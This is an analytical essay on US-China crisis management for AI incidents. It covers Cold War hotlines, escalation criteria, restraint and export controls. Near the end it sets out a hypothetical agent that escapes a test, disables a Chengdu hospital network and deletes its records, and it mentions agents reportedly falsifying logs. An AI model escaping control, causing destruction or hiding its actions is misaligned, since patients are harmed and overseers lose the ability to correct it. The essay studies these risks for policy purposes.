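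On 15 September, a month before the test, the president's senior advisers had agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack, according to McGeorge Bundy's record. But if the United States and China entered military hostilities for some other reason, the advisers would look very closely at striking the Chinese nuclear sites. Johnson agreed. The American war in Vietnam soon escalated, but the two countries avoided open hostilities with each other.

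This is one case, and the stakes in AI may be different. China's first nuclear weapon gave it a deterrent, while superintelligence might threaten the deterrents of other states. But an American president considering an attack today would have to fear Chinese nuclear retaliation, which was not a concern in 1964. American officials feared a shift in power for years, but that fear did not by itself lead to an attack.

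### What could turn a motive into an attack

The decision of September 1964 suggests that the most likely trigger is a conflict that begins over something else. Once two countries are fighting, a strike on the other's most valuable laboratories has fewer added consequences for the attacker, whose leader does not have to justify breaking the peace. In March 2026, for example, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Between the United States and China, a clash over Taiwan would be the most obvious conflict that could lead to such a strike.

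The Soviet Union came closer to attacking China's nuclear programme in 1969, again after a separate quarrel. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border that March. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. The question may have been a bluff to get Beijing to negotiate, and the two governments did begin talks in September. By then China had been a nuclear power for almost five years, so the border fighting explains the timing better than any sudden change in capability.

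A discovery about AI itself could also be a trigger. Spies might find a secret programme much further advanced than anyone had thought, or a company might announce that its system no longer needed human researchers. Such news would change what a government believed about the expected shift and might shorten the time available to respond. CNAS warns, however, that AGI may not arrive at a single moment or be visible from outside. A government might then grow suspicious without any announcement to react to.

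The most dangerous warning would be that the rival was about to use AI to disable nuclear forces. A government that believed this warning would have hours, instead of years, to decide whether to attack preemptively. The warning could be false, as the Soviet missile alarm of 1983 was, and officials would find it much harder to check what an AI system was about to do than to check a radar screen.

Sabotage may not need this kind of trigger. Intelligence agencies can prepare access to a rival's computers years in advance, and their leaders can approve a small operation without a crisis or a public justification. The risk then lies in the aftermath. If a large Chinese training run failed and investigators found American code in the system, Beijing might treat the discovery as the start of a confrontation, even if the code was meant only for spying.

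## What each explanation implies for crisis management

If incidents cause confrontation, governments need to reduce the number of incidents, establish more quickly who was responsible, and have a reliable way to talk before anyone retaliates. If a shift in power causes it, they need to slow the shift, make it easier to see, or convince the weaker side that the stronger one won't abuse its position. So far the United States and China have put most of their joint effort into communication, for which the main models come from the Cold War.

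### The hotline and the naval rules

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Khrushchev's most important letters took about half a day to reach President Kennedy. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. It carried typed messages, which gave each side time to translate and think.

The hotline's first test in a crisis came during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards the ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going to help the *Liberty*, and Kosygin passed the message to Egypt. Without that message, Soviet leaders might have thought that the United States was entering the war, though we can't know how they would have reacted.

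President Carter used the same hotline in December 1979 to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, and Soviet forces stayed for nine years. The hotline worked as well as it had in 1967, but this time there was no misunderstanding to correct.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing, crowding and sometimes hitting each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions and refrain from aiming guns or simulating attacks. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review complaints.

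Naval historians generally credit the agreement with making dangerous encounters rarer. There was no serious collision even in October 1973, when about 150 American and Soviet ships crowded the eastern Mediterranean during another Arab-Israeli war. The Soviet navy was growing quickly in those years, so the agreement seems to have reduced incidents while the balance at sea was changing. But the early 1970s were also a time of détente, which probably made captains on both sides more careful.

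In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed the Americans had no right to enter. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the two countries could not prevent the collisions because the Soviet government wanted them.

The naval rules worked partly because they were easy to check. A captain could see whether a Soviet gun was pointing at his ship, so neither navy had to admit inspectors. Rules for AI are harder to check. A foreign government watching a military operation could not tell whether a person or a machine had approved it, so it could not verify the understanding that Bessent announced after Shenzhen.

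### Unanswered calls in 2001 and 2023

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan, where the authorities detained its 24 crew members. The two countries had agreed in 1998 to set up a direct line between their presidents and hold regular talks on safety at sea. Yet the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, could not get Chinese officials to take his calls, and first met one about 12 hours after the collision. China released the crew after 11 days, when the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission.

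The same thing happened in the balloon episode of 2023. On 4 February an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing refused. President Biden later said he thought Xi had not known where the balloon was, and the Pentagon concluded that it had not collected intelligence while over the country. The episode was probably closer to an accident than it looked, and a phone call could have helped to establish that.

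Neither failure was technical. After an incident, Chinese officials often want to agree on a position among themselves before speaking to the Americans. Refusing a call is also a way to protest. And many Chinese strategists object to such channels in principle. They think a line that makes American spy flights safer also makes them more frequent, and compare it to a seat belt that encourages the Americans to drive faster.

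Chinese officers do answer calls when they want reassurance. According to Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's *Peril* (2021), General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, called his counterpart Li Zuocheng in October 2020 because intelligence suggested Chinese leaders feared an American attack. Li took the call, and Milley told him no attack was coming.

In 2001 diplomats had 11 days to agree on wording. They might have far less time after an AI incident. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports a warning from American and Chinese experts that, if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the country under attack could have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the interference. One of the experts, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, proposed a dedicated military hotline. According to BOL News'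 *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*, officials could use it to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last message would be useful because it is often all that officials can truthfully say in the first hour.

### What is known about the new channel

The September 2026 agreement contains very little about the AI incident channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, each of which has one sentence on the channel. The White House described it as being "for SI incidents", while the Chinese government wrote "for AI incidents". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

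Bessent has given the best indication of the dialogue's scope. Beyond the national security alerts he proposed in September, he said future talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

Outside experts disagree about what should count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent getting into websites or other systems without permission. Kyle Chan expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would also include deliberate attacks using AI. The choice of definition would greatly change what a channel covers. The breach of Hugging Face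 in July would probably have met Triolo's definition but might not have met Chan's, since it caused no comparable damage.

According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), the two governments had also not settled who decides that something is a serious threat to national security, or whether each country may set its own threshold. China insists on reciprocity. In late September it was unclear which Chinese official would be responsible for the channel. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the channel.

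A warning would work only if three steps succeeded. Companies run the agents, so a company would first have to notice the problem and tell its own government. Triolo says that both countries therefore need domestic rules requiring major developers to report serious incidents. The government would then have to decide to tell its rival, and the rival would have to believe it. If each step succeeded 80 per cent of the time, only about half of the warnings would have any effect.

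The Shenzhen summit did not visibly settle these questions. Officials wanted a basic framework before the summit and would work out the operating details later, sources told the South China Morning Post in October, according to 최's *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의*. Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. When reporters in Shenzhen asked what minimal safeguards would mean, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

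A near-miss earlier in the year shows how much the definition matters. Huxiu retells a CNN report, based on four sources, that an American intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report stating that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. US forces launched aircraft and prepared to board the ship. At the last moment, a senior analyst reread the report, found it baseless and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment. Biddle (2026) complains in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the technology world pays more attention to imaginary disasters than to this incident.

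No hotline would have prevented the boarding, because the Americans did not know they had made a mistake until the last moment. The remedy was a person checking the machine's output. Washington could have told Beijing about the error afterwards, but a government has little reason to report an embarrassing mistake that did no damage, and a reporting threshold based on harm would not have required it to.

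### Testing a threshold on ten incidents

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public attempt to write such a threshold, though it was not meant for the US-China channel. It sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. The paper draws on rules for epidemics, banking and air accidents, and checks its work against AI regulation as of April 2026.

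An assessor goes through the criteria in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident? If not, the assessor discards it.
2. Does the law exclude this kind of incident, for example because it is military? If so, the assessor discards it.
3. Did an AI system help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, even if nobody has been hurt.
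4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. Has recognised harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near-miss that revealed a weakness other systems share?

The result is "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer help) or "discard". Gomez and her colleagues then applied the criteria to ten incidents:

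| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Claude for espionage | Escalate |
| Users generate sexual deepfakes on a huge scale | Escalate |
| Chatbot users show signs of psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| A network of websites plants propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents exposes its database | Alert |
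| An AI agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Police in India foil an alleged ricin plot | Discard |
| The Israeli army reportedly uses AI to pick targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to report a user who later carries out a shooting | Discard |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part, and less well on harm that builds up slowly. In the deepfake and psychological cases, the harm never reached level 4 in any single category, so escalating them took judgement as well as a rule. Ten incidents are also a small sample, and the people who wrote the criteria applied them.

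The paper criticises existing laws for applying only after harm has occurred. California's law on frontier models, for example, treats the theft of a model as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may know about the theft but never see the harm, which is seen by people who don't know about the theft. Developers therefore have most of the early evidence but the least incentive to share it.

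The criteria have two serious gaps when applied to a channel between rivals. If the governments exclude military AI, as many laws do, the assessor would discard the cargo-ship incident at the second step, although it came closer to an armed clash than anything in the table. The criteria also leave out intent, because health officials need to hear about an outbreak whether or not someone caused it, but intent is the main thing Washington or Beijing will want to know about an incident involving the other. In the espionage case, which the criteria would escalate, the US government would be using a safety channel to tell China about an attack that Anthropic had traced to Chinese state hackers.

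### Showing restraint

The negotiators did not design the incident channel to address the fear of being overtaken, and Huxiu reports that US trade representative Jamieson Greer kept chip controls off the agenda.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how Washington could reduce other states' fear that AI is about to give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. They propose that Washington credibly commit not to threaten those states' survival, even if it gained the power to do so.

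Two problems make such a commitment hard to believe. The *power shift problem* is the commitment problem on a larger scale. If AI made the US economy many times larger, a fine that looks enormous today would become negligible. The *type shift problem* is that a country's intentions can change. An adversary may trust the current administration but fear the next one, or fear that overwhelming power would distort anyone's judgement.

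One set of remedies consists of *costly signals*, actions that a state would not take unless it meant what it said. They differ in when the state pays:

- With *tied hands*, it pays later, but only if it breaks its word. A president who makes a public promise risks his country's reputation.
- With *sunk costs*, it pays now, whatever happens. Scrapping a weapon is an example.
- With *installment costs*, it commits itself to paying over time, as it would by funding a permanent inspectorate.
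- With *reducible costs*, it pays now but can recover some of the money later, depending on what it does.

Patell and Guest doubt that signals that only convey information would be enough. If an aggressive government valued world domination at 100 and its reputation at 10, it would make the promise, wait until it had the power, and then break its word. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. A penalty large enough to change such a government's mind might be politically impossible.

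They therefore add *foreclosure guarantees*, their term for steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to crush its rivals. The measures that need no great technical breakthrough include diplomacy, hardware that prevents AI from acquiring certain capabilities, and rules on secret programmes, staff and war powers. Another is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into *model specs*, the documents that set out how a model should behave. More speculative options include escrow arrangements and systems that degrade automatically. Of the practical measures, the model specs look weakest to me, because a government could secretly have a private copy of the model retrained.

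An adversary can hold back more easily when it is unsure how much danger it faces. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 70 per cent chance that the United States would use it to crush rivals. If these chances are independent, the adversary's chance of being crushed is about 34 per cent. If a preventive attack would certainly remove that danger but do the adversary a fifth as much harm as being crushed, it attacks whenever the danger exceeds 20 per cent. Washington could bring the danger just under that threshold by lowering the adversary's last estimate, that the United States would crush its rivals, from 70 to 40 per cent, which would not require proving that the United States was harmless.

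Even a fully credible US promise never to threaten China's existence would leave the United States able to dictate terms over trade or Taiwan. In Fearon's account, a declining state fears this kind of bad peace. The promise would make war less likely but leave most of the reasons for sabotage and economic coercion in place.

### Why AI resists ordinary arms control

States could also agree to limit the shift itself, as they once limited battleships. This is harder for some technologies than others. Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, and Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that whether states can control it depends on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use and how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces.

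If military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, inspectors must examine them closely to detect cheating. If the technology is also in wide use, close inspection exposes company secrets and military plans unrelated to the treaty. Each government wants inspections intrusive enough to catch its rival but limited enough to protect its own secrets, and there may be no set of rules that does both. Long-range missiles are easier to inspect because they have no civilian version and are kept at a few military sites, which helps explain why the superpowers could count each other's missiles from space.

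Military uses of AI are hard to distinguish from civilian ones because both can rely on the same chips and often the same model. To find out what a data centre was training, an inspector would need to see some of the most valuable secrets in the economy. Counting chips would expose fewer of those secrets but provide weaker evidence of how the chips were being used.

Governments may do better with rules about conduct, as they did at sea. Jiang proposes red lines against AI that decides on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise both countries could use the phrase while giving their machines very different amounts of freedom. Either country could accept such rules without giving up its lead, but they wouldn't reassure a government that fears that lead.

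### Making the shift matter less

RAND's AGI Rideout strategy doesn't require a treaty or trust. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to build resilience and develop ways to counter whatever military capabilities a rival's AI produces, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it.

In the bargaining models, this would reduce the shift in power that a government has to fear. Suppose a rival's AGI would raise its chance of winning a war from 50 to 90 per cent, and war would destroy a tenth of what the two sides are disputing. In Powell's model, a very patient declining state attacks over any shift larger than about 11 points, so it would attack over this shift of 40. It would not attack if its defences could hold the rival's chance to 60 per cent, because the shift would then be only 10 points.

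Countermeasures are hard to plan because nobody knows in detail what they would have to counter. Some would also look threatening, since a team that studies how to disable a rival's AI weapons is acquiring the means to attack them. But a country can start on backup systems and better network security without negotiating with anyone, and both would also limit the damage from an accident.

### Export controls as remedy and cause

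Washington's main structural policy is its chip controls. The case for them is that they slow China down, so the United States has less reason to fear losing its lead and more time to make its own systems safe. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reported.

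But a policy that protects the American lead also worsens China's prospects. In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets to restrain it after it advanced into Indochina, and the freeze soon cut off Japan's oil. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from America, and its navy had reserves for perhaps two years. Its leaders concluded that they had to fight soon or lose the ability to fight.

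A chip cutoff sets a less pressing deadline than an oil cutoff, because China can keep using the chips it has and make more of its own, though worse ones. Trump acknowledged on 20 November that if America did not sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". Controls therefore make China fall behind gradually, and states can usually adjust to gradual shifts. The danger would grow if Washington suddenly cut off all supply when more computing power seemed about to bring AGI.

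Abolishing the export controls would ease Beijing's fear but increase Washington's, because China would catch up faster and Washington would expect to be overtaken. No level of control reassures both governments, but Washington can choose how abruptly it changes the rules. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China needs to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". A schedule announced well ahead would give Beijing less reason to fear the next round, although it would also give Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

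Export controls have also historically been far less effective for software and data than for physical goods, as Sherman (2026) points out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*. If Washington extended the controls from chips to models, it might provoke Beijing without keeping the models out of China.

### One accident in two settings

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a conflict. Chan's hospital example can serve as one. Suppose an agent built by an American company escapes from a test, then gets into and disables the network of a large hospital in Chengdu. Several patients die. The agent also deletes the records of what it did, much as OpenAI's agents tried to falsify logs in July.

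The company knows it has lost control of an agent, which calls for immediate escalation under Gomez and her colleagues' criteria. Investigators in Chengdu know only that the hospital's computers have failed. They may not be able to show that AI was involved, let alone whose it was. Beijing would therefore first learn about the agent from Washington if the company and the government both reported promptly, and otherwise from its own spies.

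What Beijing concludes depends on what it believed beforehand. In a stable year, its officials might think there was a 2 per cent chance that such an attack was deliberate. If they expected the United States to pull far ahead, they might say 20 per cent, because they could imagine a rehearsal for something larger. The numbers in the table are invented, and Bayes' rule connects them:

| What Beijing learns | Chance the attack was deliberate: stable balance | Chance the attack was deliberate: China expects to fall behind |
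|---|---|---|
| The hospital is down | 2% | 20% |
| The agent hid its tracks (three times as likely in a deliberate attack) | 6% | 43% |
| Washington says it was an accident | 4% | 43% |
| Washington hands over the full records (ten times as likely after an accident) | 0.4% | 7% |

In the stable case, a call from Washington saying the attack was an accident lowers Beijing's estimate of the probability that it was deliberate, because Beijing thinks the Americans would be somewhat less likely to claim an accident if they had ordered the attack. In the tense case, Beijing expects them to claim an accident either way, so the call doesn't change its estimate. Only evidence that is hard to fake lowers it.

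The evidence is also hardest to get when tensions are high. The records might show how the company's best model works, which a country guarding its lead least wants to reveal to a rival. The two governments would face the dilemma Vaynman and Volpe describe, with only a few hours to resolve it. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

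If the balance of capability were stable, Beijing would probably respond by demanding compensation, arrests and a ban on the company's products. The two governments might also tighten their rules together, since an accident that frightens both can make talking easier. If Beijing feared being overtaken, it might put its cyber forces on alert, cut off mineral exports or disable something of similar value in America. Waiting for records that could show whether Washington was responsible would seem risky, because officials would worry that the same agent was already inside the power grid. If they retaliated and the records then cleared Washington, American leaders would face pressure to retaliate in turn.

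Beijing would find it harder to explain a similar accident in the United States. If an AI agent disabled a hospital in Ohio, it might be running on Chinese software operated by a stranger in a third country, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. Beijing would have no records to hand over, so U.S. officials would have trouble telling whether its denial was honest.

### The cost of the wrong diagnosis

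If fear of decline is the main danger but governments treat accidents as the main danger, they will build a good hotline and feel safer than they are. They may also postpone the harder work on restraint and resilience because the talks seem to be going well. In a crisis, the two leaders will be able to reach each other at once but, as in 1979, have nothing reassuring to say.

If accidents are the main danger and governments see only a struggle for power, they will focus on chips and secrecy. Each will tend to see the other's accidents as deliberate acts of competition and treat requests for information as spying. They could then confront each other over a failure at a hospital that neither had any interest in attacking. They would also restrain or slow their AI development unnecessarily, and the United States could give up part of a real advantage by doing so.

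A crisis communication channel, which helps contain triggering incidents, needs some technical staff, an agreed threshold and reporting rules for a handful of companies. Restraint and resilience, which address shifts in capability, cost much more and take years. A government that can't tell which explanation is right should therefore start with the channel, even if it suspects that shifts in capability matter more.

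Both kinds of remedy are worth pursuing because they reinforce each other. In the earlier example with a yearly risk of 18.5 per cent, halving either the number of incidents or the chance that each escalates brings the risk to just under 10 per cent, and doing both brings it below 5 per cent. Safer agents and better reporting would reduce the number of incidents. Restraint and resilience would help lower the chance of escalation by making a government less ready to assume the worst.

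Under either explanation, running the AI talks through the trade negotiations is a weakness of the present arrangement. Beijing has cut off contacts to protest over other issues, as it did with the military dialogues in 2022, and new chip controls could give it a reason to do so again. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls in its title for a habit of talking. American and Soviet naval officers had such a habit, meeting every year to discuss near-collisions while their governments went on competing over almost everything else.
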